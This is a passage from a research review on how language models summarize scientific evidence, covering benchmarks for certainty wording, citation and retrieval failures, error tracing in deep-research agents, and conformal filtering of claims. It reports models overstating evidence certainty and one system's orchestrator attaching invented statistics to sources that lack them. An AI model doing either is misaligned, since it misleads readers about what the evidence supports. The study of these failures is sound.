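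Jung and colleagues scored free-text conclusions on 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews, while blocking access to the reviews. They split each conclusion into atomic claims and calculated

precision = (share of claims the review supports) × (1 − share it contradicts)

If the review supports six claims out of ten and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the reviewers' own claims that the answer covers, and F1 combines the two. The best of the original eight systems, o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.337. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, reached 0.411, and the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. The measure is strict, because a claim the review doesn't support lowers the score even if there is good evidence for it elsewhere.

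In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) scored the wording of answers separately from the verdict. Four models with downloadable weights searched for evidence on 65 questions from reviews published between July and October 2026. When the models were allowed to find the review, they missed the direction of the effect in only 3% to 7% of runs, but their wording failed to match the certainty of the evidence in 19% to 33%. The wording was too strong in 78% of these mismatches. Typically, a model stated that the evidence was of low certainty but then wrote that the treatment "makes little or no difference" instead of "may make little or no difference".

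The mismatch was most common for low-certainty evidence, at 48% of runs, and rare for very low certainty, at 5%. The models in MedEvidence almost never concluded "uncertain effect" from the studies alone, so it seems much easier for a model to repeat a reviewer's statement that the evidence is very uncertain than to reach that conclusion itself. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. When Gumus blocked the reviews, the errors mostly understated the certainty instead. In a sample of 17 failed answers, 10 understated it and 2 overstated it.

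Models also graded the answers in this study, and physicians have not yet checked the grades. One answer called the evidence high-certainty and said there was little or no difference, although the reviewers considered the effect very uncertain. It passed because it later mentioned low to very low certainty. Testers who grade free text should therefore look for contradictions within an answer as well as for the right phrase.

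### Other fields and changing verdicts

Most of these tests cover medicine, and those based on reviews mainly concern whether a treatment works. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models on laboratory biology and genetics and got a different result. They showed models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain cell type. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average of (p − θ)², where p is the model's probability and θ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

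Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not do significantly better than that. They ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities were too low. This may be partly because the team had made exactly half the hypotheses true, which the models had no way of knowing. Telling the models to start from 50% only modestly improved the match between their probabilities and the outcomes. Although their probabilities were too low overall, the models also changed their estimates too much in response to individual results.

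The answer key used to grade a model can be uncertain too. Two doctors in Jung and colleagues' study agreed 69% of the time on whether a review supported, contradicted or did not address a claim. Reviews' conclusions also change as evidence accumulates. For 29 questions, Gumus could compare a review with an earlier version, and the conclusion had changed for 11 of them. A model that gives the older conclusion may be accurately reporting the earlier version, so a tester should record the date of the review and check which version the model used.

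MedEvidence also leaves out one of the hardest kinds of conclusion, in which reviewers report a difference but are very uncertain about it. The annotators discarded these questions as ambiguous. A good answer to one has to state both the direction of the difference and the uncertainty, and none of the five verdicts covers both.

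## Retrieving papers before answering

A model that answers from memory can use only what it retained about a study from training. Retrieval puts text from the papers in the prompt, so the model can copy their figures and hedges, and it gives readers links to follow. However, models often misjudge evidence even when they have the right papers, and retrieval adds steps that can omit a condition or a contrary study.

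Citations can go wrong in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited work does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. In a content-grounding failure, the cited work does not support the answer's claim, even if the work is real. In the tests described below, searching first prevented most reference failures, but its effect on content-grounding failures varied widely between models.

### From a question to a cited answer

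A retrieval system first turns the question into one or more searches, using either the user's own words or queries written by a model. Some search engines look for matching words. Others compare lists of numbers that represent meaning, so they can find papers that use different terms. With either method, a question worded to favor one answer can bring back papers that support it. McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes a September 2025 test of Consensus, a search tool for academic papers. When the tester asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction to the skin, the answer was favorable. When the tester asked for the "scientific consensus" on cupping, Consensus used different papers and reported that there was too little high-quality evidence.

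A system can reduce this problem by adding neutral queries, queries about harms and null results, and a separate query for each product in the question. A single search for "oral cholera vaccine effectiveness" might return only trials of Dukoral and Shanchol, and a model asked about Euvichol could then report figures from those trials as Euvichol's.

A search usually finds more papers than a model can use, so the system has to rank them and decide how many to keep. Most systems rank papers by similarity to the question, which doesn't measure a study's quality and may leave out studies with conflicting results. For example, the two Dukoral trials in the cholera review had sharply different results. A system that found only one of them would make the vaccine look excellent or make two doses look useless, depending on which trial it found, even if it quoted that trial accurately. The best protection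 is to look for a systematic review first, and then for studies published after the review's search date.

Counting papers for and against a claim is a poor way to combine them. For some questions, Consensus displays a colored bar showing how many papers answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". On whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the bar leaned towards "yes", but according to the text beside it, there was not enough evidence in humans. The bar did not appear to account for study quality.

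When a search finds nothing relevant, the system should report what it searched and stop there, because an empty result can mean that no study exists or that the search missed it. The Cochrane reviewers searched broadly before reporting that they had found no Euvichol trials. A tool that runs one query on one index can't make as strong a statement. Consensus handled one invented disease well, reporting no relevant papers on "venous vitreous adenoma". But when the tester asked about a drug for "rectal meningioma", a cancer the tester had also made up, Consensus explained the lack of papers with an unsupported claim, saying that research was "limited" because the disease was "extremely rare".

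After choosing papers, the system can read their abstracts, selected passages or full text. In September 2025, the free Quick mode of Consensus summarized up to 10 papers from their abstracts alone. Pro mode covered up to 20 papers and Deep mode up to 50, and both used the full text only when it was open access or available through a connected university library. Abstracts rarely have room for every subgroup, missing measurement and change of method. A citation doesn't show how much of a paper the model read, so the system should state this for each one.

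Reading passages instead of whole papers saves space but can separate a result from its conditions. In the cholera review, only the rating beside the two-year Shanchol result shows that its certainty is moderate. If a program separates that rating from the sentence reporting the result, the model receives a firm verb and the 64% figure with no sign of doubt. To prevent this, a system can keep tables whole, include the sentences around each passage, and store the population, dose, follow-up and certainty rating with each result.

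Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked snippets that two research systems had copied from web documents. In 3.8% of one system's snippets and 6.4% of the other's, extraction had removed necessary context, so the full document did not support the snippet as it stood. These rates are low, but they don't show that extraction preserves conditions. The test would probably pass a snippet that had lost only its certainty rating, because the full document still contains the sentence.

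When the model writes the answer, it can work through the documents one at a time or combine several. When it combines them, it can more easily attach one study's condition to another study's result or fill a gap from memory. The wording can also change from one run to the next. The McGill tester asked Consensus three times how safe acetaminophen is during pregnancy. All three answers mentioned a possible link to neurodevelopmental problems in the child, but only one added that the mother's illness or fever might explain the link. On low birth weight, two answers cited "some studies" that had found no increased risk, while the third cited "large studies and systematic reviews".

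A librarian at the Université de Montréal found a sharper contradiction. For a question about rebuilding the mouth after cancer surgery, Quick mode reported more complications with one type of tissue flap than with another, and Pro mode reported fewer. When the McGill tester repeated the question, both modes reported fewer, so Quick mode's answer had reversed. The original contradiction may therefore not be due to the two modes reading different amounts of each paper, though that is the obvious explanation. Anyone judging such a tool should run each question several times and compare the caveats as well as the conclusions.

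Finally, the system attaches citations. The model can write them as it goes, or a program can match sentences to sources afterwards. A citation may end up supporting only half of its sentence, as in this constructed example:

> Constructed example: Two doses of Euvichol prevent about 64% of cholera cases over two years (Cochrane review of oral cholera vaccines).

The review of cholera vaccines gives the 64% estimate for Shanchol and has no estimate for Euvichol. Anyone who checked only that the review exists and contains the number would accept the claim.

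### HalluHard

In *HALLUHARD* (February 2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues compared the same models with and without web search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2023, so that the tested models had probably seen the papers in training. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The medical questions came from guidelines published before 2023, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Experts in each field reviewed all the questions.

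Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two answers, another model uses the conversation to write a natural follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. This makes the answers checkable, though most users would ask for fewer citations.

To limit the cost, the team used 100 opening questions from each field except programming and sampled five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model and field. The rate it reports for these fields is

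H = (claims with a reference failure, a content-grounding failure or both) / (claims that the judge could check)

For programming, it counted whole answers that contained at least one invented package, function or installation command.

### How the judge checks a claim

The judge is a series of steps run by language models, mainly GPT-5-mini. One model extracts each atomic claim that has a citation. For each claim, the judge runs up to five rounds of web search, with five results per round, and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF in each round. It splits their text into blocks and keeps the roughly 1,500 words that best match the claim. It then gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. If it can't reach a verdict, a model with its own web search takes over.

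Under the instructions for legal cases, which resemble those for papers and guidelines, a reference fails if any detail in the citation is wrong, and a claim fails on content if the source supports it only in part. A failed reference can therefore be either an invented work or a real one cited with the wrong year.

To validate the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. The table compares three automatic judges with the students' final verdicts. SAFE, an older method, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays.

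| Judge | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

With about 120 claims, the 87.9% figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, so the ranking of the three judges on content is uncertain. The figure is also not adjusted for agreement by chance. If the ten answers failed on content as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers without search, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with the students about 74% of the time. HalluHard's judge did better, but it is itself a retrieval system, and it may miss support outside the 1,500 words it keeps.

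### What web search changed

The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both with and without search. Both came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. The first three columns below give the team's figures for research questions, and the last two are calculated from these. The fourth column is the total minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims that cite a correctly identified source that does not support them. The last column divides the fourth by all the claims with a correct reference.

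| Model | Reference failure | Content-grounding failure | Either | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported, among claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 24% |

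Search cut reference failures by about four fifths in both models, but it differed in how much it reduced claims that cited a correctly identified source that did not support them. In GPT-5.2 Thinking, these made up nearly half of all claims, and search barely changed that share. It mostly replaced wrong references with right ones. A reader who saw the references improve might trust the answers more, even though unsupportive sources remained almost as common. In Claude Opus 4.5, search halved the share of claims with this problem.

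On medical guidelines, search lowered the total failure rate from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the rate rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases (from 33.5% to 35.6%) and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming (from 25.7% to 29.0%).

### Why content lags behind references

Fan and colleagues give an example from their own field. A model's answer described SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions discussed earlier, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the SimpleQA paper with the correct authors and year. The paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time, but a reader could not have discovered the error from the title alone.

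A paper's title and authors appear all over the web, while the details of its method or results may appear only in the full text. Training data therefore contains the title more often than the details, and search results display the title. To confirm a detail, the system has to open the paper, but the tested models could not directly open PDF files from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model could find the right paper and cite it correctly but still describe it using only training data or a short extract.

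The choice of sources probably explains some of the gap between the two models. Claude Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 Thinking more often found research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and read, so claims based on it are more likely to pass. Claude's lower rate does not necessarily mean it would report a research paper more accurately. Anyone who needs answers from the original studies should test the models on those, with the full text supplied.

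Failures also became more common in later turns, except in programming. The model's input includes its earlier answers, and it may build on their mistakes. On research questions, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. Since most did not reappear, direct repetition can explain only part of the rise, but it is still a good reason to ask an important question in a new conversation.

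### Obscure papers and invented ones

The same team ran another test to see when models decline to answer. It wrote 350 short questions, including some about artworks and research papers. Some of these works were real but obscure, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others did not exist. The questions followed the same templates, such as asking for a paper's authors or its DOI, a permanent identifier.

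The models declined more often when the work was invented and gave more wrong answers when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure title appears in the training data just enough to encourage a guess, while an invented one does not appear at all. This fits the experiments on familiar names, in which partial recognition suppressed a model's default refusal. It also suggests that a tool tested only with made-up papers or diseases will look safer than it is, so tests should include real papers that few people have cited.

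Training a model to reason had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer more often than the version without reasoning, particularly on obscure works, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern. The questions were all about bibliographic and factual details, so the test does not show how models treat an obscure study's findings.

### What HalluHard leaves out

HalluHard does not test hedged findings separately. Many of its research questions call for textbook explanations, such as how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, handles people whose outcome is unknown. The model that extracts claims is instructed to skip hedges and expressions of uncertainty, at least in the published instructions for legal cases. A correct "the evidence is very uncertain" may therefore never reach the judge, so the model being tested would get no credit for it.

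Certainty inflation can still count as a failure, because the judge's instructions don't allow a claim to be more certain than its source. But the results combine these cases with invented figures, dropped conditions and every other unsupported claim, so they don't show how often a model using search keeps a source's "may". The method also checks only claims that have a citation, so an invented percentage in an uncited sentence would not count toward the rate.

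### OpenScholar

General chatbots search the open web, but some systems search only the scientific literature. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open system of this kind, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. The system draws on 45 million open-access papers, split into passages of about 250 words, each labeled with its paper's title. One model finds candidate passages and another reorders them by relevance to the question. The writing model then drafts an answer, criticizes it, searches again if something is missing, and revises. A final pass adds missing citations.

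The design addresses several of the failures described above. The second search can find material that the first query missed, and the system reads parts of the full text instead of abstracts alone. But studies behind a paywall are still missing, and a title attached to a passage seldom gives the length of follow-up or the certainty of the evidence.

The team tested OpenScholar on ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. A version built on a small model with 8 billion parameters scored 5% higher for correctness than GPT-4o and 7% higher than PaperQA2, another system for searching papers. GPT-4o on its own invented between 78% and 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

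Experts also compared the answers with ones that other experts had written. They preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers 51% of the time, GPT-4o's unaided answers 32% of the time, and GPT-4o's answers within OpenScholar 70% of the time. Because the last two used the same writing model, the increase from 32% to 70% is good evidence that retrieval and revision helped. It is weaker evidence that they reduced unsupported details, because a reader can prefer an answer for its coverage or organization without checking every sentence.

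### The promise that every citation is real

Several companies advertise that their tools can't invent references. Consensus promises that "Every paper we cite is guaranteed to be real", according to the McGill article, but acknowledges that its model could misread a paper. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Scite Assistant, Undermind and Elicit make the same claim openly or by implication, and that academic search tools have been tested far less than general chatbots.

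The promise is credible if the program controls the citations. Suppose the search returns ten papers, the model can refer to them only by number, and the program replaces each number with the stored record. The model then can't cite any other paper. A model that writes out its own references can still get them wrong after searching, which may be why GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 had reference failure rates of 6% to 7% even with web search. The McGill tester checked many, but not all, of Consensus's citations and found no invented ones.

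The restriction applies only to the list of references, so the model can still write anything in the sentences around them. The claim that rectal meningioma is "extremely rare" is an example of what the restriction doesn't prevent. As Tay points out, matching a DOI can show that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

The promise can also become broader when other people repeat it. The McGill article says Consensus rules out fake citations and wrong facts "drawn from the AI's internal memory". University of Virginia Library's *To avoid AI hallucinations, try Consensus* omits the limit to facts from memory and says the tool cannot make up sources or "cite wrong facts". But its next sentence says the tool might summarize a real source incorrectly, in which case it would cite a wrong fact.

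A tool can cite only real papers and still cite many that do not support its statements. DeSci Labs' *Zero hallucinated citations* reports that the company's own tool, SciWeave, which draws on an open index of about 300 million works, cited no invented papers. On neuroscience questions, however, its citation precision was 51% and its citation recall was 45%. By the usual definitions, this means that about half of its citations on these questions did not support the statements they accompanied, and that 45% of its statements were supported by their citations.

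The same page gives GPT-5.2 a precision of 44% and reports that 62% of its citations were invented. An invented paper can't support anything, so the model's precision over all citations could be at most 38%. The company must have calculated the two figures in different ways, for instance by averaging one of them over answers. The comparison is a weak basis for choosing a tool, but the 51% is informative because a company has no reason to understate its own product's precision.

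### Agents that write long reports

Deep research systems plan an investigation, run many searches and write a report of several pages. These reports contain more citations than most readers would check. In the data for *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro system cited 11,309 web addresses across 100 research questions, or about 113 per question, and OpenAI's system cited 4,121.

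Such a system usually divides the work between several agents, which are models with separate tasks. A searcher compresses what it finds, a researcher turns this into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each agent may see only what the previous one passed on. In the tests of repeated paraphrasing described earlier, some models made a sentence sound more certain with each round. A research system also rewrites its findings repeatedly, so it may have the same problem.

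In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to particular agents in three open systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. These were the top three open systems on a leaderboard for research reports in May 2026. For 20 research tasks, the team sampled up to ten sentences from each kind of agent and compared each one with the material that agent had received. A sentence could fail in four ways:

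- The agent's material did not fully support it (hallucination).
- It relied on material that had no citation.
- It had support from cited material but carried no citation itself.
- Its citations covered only part of the material behind it.

GPT-5-mini made these judgments, and its verdict matched the final human label on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The table shows how often each kind of agent made a mistake. For snippets, the only possible mistake was the loss of context described above.

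| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy snippets from a document | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Summarize one document | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize all the results of a search | 62.0% | | |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Write chapters | | 61.6% | |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, and error rates rose sharply when an agent had to combine several. The underlying model also matters. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, while the other two systems use their strongest model only for the final report. The study did not swap models between tasks, so its results can't fully separate the effect of task difficulty from that of a weaker model.

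### Which agent caused the errors

Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed one in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The team also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to where the errors arose. It attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator.

These shares probably exaggerate the orchestrator's part. The tracing method begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then leaves out the citation, the method records only the orchestrator's mistake.

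The type of error matters more to a reader than its origin. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, compared with 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. Multiplying these shares by the proportion of sentences that failed suggests that roughly 13% of the sentences needing a citation had unsupported content in AI-Q's reports, 8% in MS-Agent's and 88% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent had much worse citations than AI-Q but apparently less invented content. Some of its reports cited an agent's notes by their internal numbers instead of citing the original documents, which prevents readers from checking the claims but does not make the claims false. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that did not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so a high quality score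 does not rule out invented figures.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 research tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets in place of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. In the table, citation recall and precision are defined as above, and the ranges are standard errors.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
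|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction on citations | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The gains in recall are only a little larger than the standard errors, so 50 tasks are too few to establish them firmly. The gain in precision from using snippets is better supported and agrees with the finding that agents made fewer mistakes when they worked from one document. Neither change reduced the measured quality of the reports. When the evidence is uncertain, passing on the original snippets also gives the final writer the researchers' own hedges, if the snippets include them.

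## Matching the detail and wording of an answer to the evidence

Even after a system finds the right papers, it must choose how much detail to include in its answer. Leaving out a doubtful figure avoids the risk of an unsupported detail but gives the reader less information. Researchers have developed methods for making this choice claim by claim, but have tested them mostly on biographies and general-knowledge questions.

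### What each added detail costs

Suppose somebody writing without the cholera review thinks there is a 95% chance that two doses of Shanchol reduce cholera. If they do, the writer sees a 50% chance that they prevent at least half of cases. If both of those are true, the writer sees a 50% chance that protection lasts at least three years. The probability that the whole answer is right is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2375

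or about 24%. The direction alone has a 95% chance of being right, and the direction and size together have 47.5%. The full answer sounds the best informed, but it would be wrong about three times in four. The multiplication is valid even if the details are related, because each probability after the first already assumes that the earlier details are true.

Removing detail makes an answer safer only if the shorter claim follows from the longer one. For example, "Two doses of Shanchol reduced cholera by 64% over two years" implies that two doses reduced cholera over two years, but not that Shanchol reduces cholera by 64%, because leaving out the number of doses and the time period broadens the claim.

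### Backing off to a vaguer claim

Under the scoring rule described earlier, which penalizes wrong guesses, a writer can either include a detail or leave it out. A third option is to back off, which means replacing the claim with a vaguer one that the evidence supports. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which stated in February 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. "The telescope has taken pictures of such planets" would have been correct and still informative.

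One method has the model split its answer into atomic claims and rate its confidence in each. For any claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The program keeps the most specific version rated above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then joins the remaining claims into a text.

To compare this with simply deleting doubtful claims, the team needed a measure of how much information a claim carries. It used

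I = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that kind)

Of about 12.4 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. Goren and colleagues averaged the error rate over different amounts of retained information. On biographies by GPT-5.2, making claims vaguer lowered this average by 36% compared with deleting them. Across five models, the reduction averaged 21% on biographies and 13% on a second set of questions. The measure has no obvious equivalent for effect sizes, and Goren and colleagues note that medical uses would need their own measure.

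*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which deleting doubtful claims worked nearly as well as also allowing vaguer versions of them. GPT-5.4 answered 2,280 questions with 11,705 claims, about 900 of them unsupported. Deletion alone left 10,823 claims, about 130 of them unsupported. Allowing vaguer versions as well left 11,085, about 150 of them unsupported. Withholding whole answers that looked too doubtful removed far more supported claims, leaving only 7,365 claims in total. Most of the benefit therefore came from judging each claim separately, and allowing vaguer versions added a little more.

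### Setting the threshold

All these methods need a threshold, but a model that states 85% confidence isn't necessarily right 85% of the time. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the share of answers containing an error below a set limit. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers to limit errors on new ones.

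In their version, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims, each of which gets a score. The best scoring method they tried had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of those answers supported each claim. The program drops claims that score too low, and GPT-4 merges the rest.

To set the threshold for a 10% error allowance with 99 calibration questions:

1. Have the model answer all 99 questions, and score every claim.
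2. Have people label each claim as right or wrong.
3. For each question, record the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim. If an answer has no wrong claims, record the lowest possible score.
4. Sort the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = 90.
5. From then on, keep only claims that score above it.

If an answer has correct claims scoring 0.9 and 0.5 and wrong ones scoring 0.7 and 0.3, its recorded score is 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 would remove both wrong claims and the correct one at 0.5.

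The method works because the new question's score, which could be recorded if somebody labeled its claims, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 questions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest score of the other 99, and in that case the threshold removes every wrong claim from the new answer.

This reasoning depends on the calibration questions and the new one being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if somebody had shuffled them together. A threshold set on questions about well-known drugs gives no guarantee for questions about obscure ones. The guarantee also applies only to the average over questions. If nine questions in ten were easy, a system could meet a 90% target by giving error-free answers to 98% of the easy questions and only 18% of the hard ones. Users who ask mainly about unsettled evidence would then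 get error-free answers much less than 90% of the time.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets and labeled the claims themselves. On biographies, only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's original answers were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping roughly half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the error-free share from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims.

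The method's proof assumes that deleting one claim leaves the meaning of the others unchanged. If a program treats "Shanchol prevented 64% of cases" and "follow-up lasted two years" as separate claims, it can delete the second and leave the first without its condition. When splitting an answer about research findings, the program should therefore keep each result in the same claim as its conditions and certainty rating.

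### What happens without an answer key

The threshold depends on the labels, so someone must be able to judge which claims are correct. When the evidence is unsettled, reviewers cannot label a claim as true, but they can label whether a given body of evidence supports it. The guarantee then covers faithfulness to the evidence, which is what a reader of such an answer needs, but it does not ensure that later trials will agree.

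Without any labels there is no guarantee, and the scores can only help decide which claims to check first. Many teams have a model supply the labels instead. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that systematic errors by such a model can make the target less meaningful in practice. Random errors can instead make the filter too strict. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies a related method to descriptions of images, flipping 15% of the labels at random raised the threshold. The filtered descriptions contained almost no errors, but the system abstained in 77% of cases, up from 25%. A consistent bias is more dangerous, because a labeling model that always accepts a certain kind of false claim could make the threshold too lenient. For example, if it treats "reduces" and "may reduce" as equivalent, the filter will let through claims that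 overstate certainty.

### Later tests of filtering

An answer with no claims left contains no errors, so it counts as correct. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measures how much this matters, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which ran up to three searches per question before answering. The table shows the results for 60 of the questions typed into Google. The last column, calculated from the two before it, counts empty answers as supported.

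| Target | Questions with any answer left | Fully supported, among those | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 98% |

With a 95% target, the system met its goal mostly by deleting whole answers. About one in nine of the answers it kept still contained an unsupported claim. GPT-6 Luna labeled the claims itself, so the real rate could be higher or lower. On a set of trivia questions, the system kept 51% of the answers with the same target.

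*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the exchangeability assumption fails. The researchers set the threshold using GPT-4's answers and then applied it to answers by other models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. The threshold should therefore be recalibrated whenever the model or the kind of question changes. The study also found that small programs trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

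Other researchers have tried to refine this method. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each question, so that answers to easy questions can keep more of their claims than answers to hard ones. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) combines thresholds with backing off by rewriting a claim until it is vague enough to hold at a chosen level of confidence.

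### Whether hedging words track a model's confidence

A model can also keep a doubtful claim and add a hedge, but this helps readers only if the hedge has a consistent meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They required a model to use "perhaps" for roughly the same level of confidence each time, even if people use the word differently.

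Liu and Cohan estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. If 2 answers out of 10 do so, the confidence is 0.8. The value of a hedge is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge. They then checked how far this value was from the model's confidence in new sentences, and whether the hedges stayed in the same order from one dataset to another. They counted sentences without a hedge as a separate category. The table shows five of the models and gives the consistency of the order both with and without that category. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship.

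| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, different dataset | Correlation of order | Correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Hedges were fairly predictable within one dataset, but less so in a new one. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The last two columns suggest that most of these models distinguish hedging from not hedging but don't reliably rank one hedge above another. The presence of a hedge can therefore be informative, but a model's "likely" doesn't necessarily express more confidence than its "possibly".

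This kind of consistency is the wrong target for research findings in one respect. A model given the cholera review might write "probably reduces" in every sample because the certainty rating is moderate. Liu and Cohan's measure of model uncertainty would then put its internal confidence close to 1, although "probably" correctly describes the uncertainty in the evidence.

### Training a model to express its uncertainty

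Preference training can teach models to sound too confident, but developers can also reward them for reporting their confidence accurately. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

In the first stage, the model writes an answer with a confidence score for each sentence. It earns a higher reward if the scores match its internal confidence, again estimated from repeated answers. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, format and the match between confidence and accuracy, so that the model can't gain by giving worse answers. The model also predicts how many of its own scores will match. If F_pred is its prediction and F_gold the actual share, the quality of the prediction is

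Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

When an answer's confidence scores are better than average for that question, training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 80% and the true share is 60%, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicts 90% and the true share is 10%, the multiplier is only 1.36. Among good answers, training therefore favors those in which the model judged itself more accurately.

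In the second stage, another model replaces the scores with suitable hedges and smooths the text. Separating the stages lets a developer change the style for a new audience without repeating the training.

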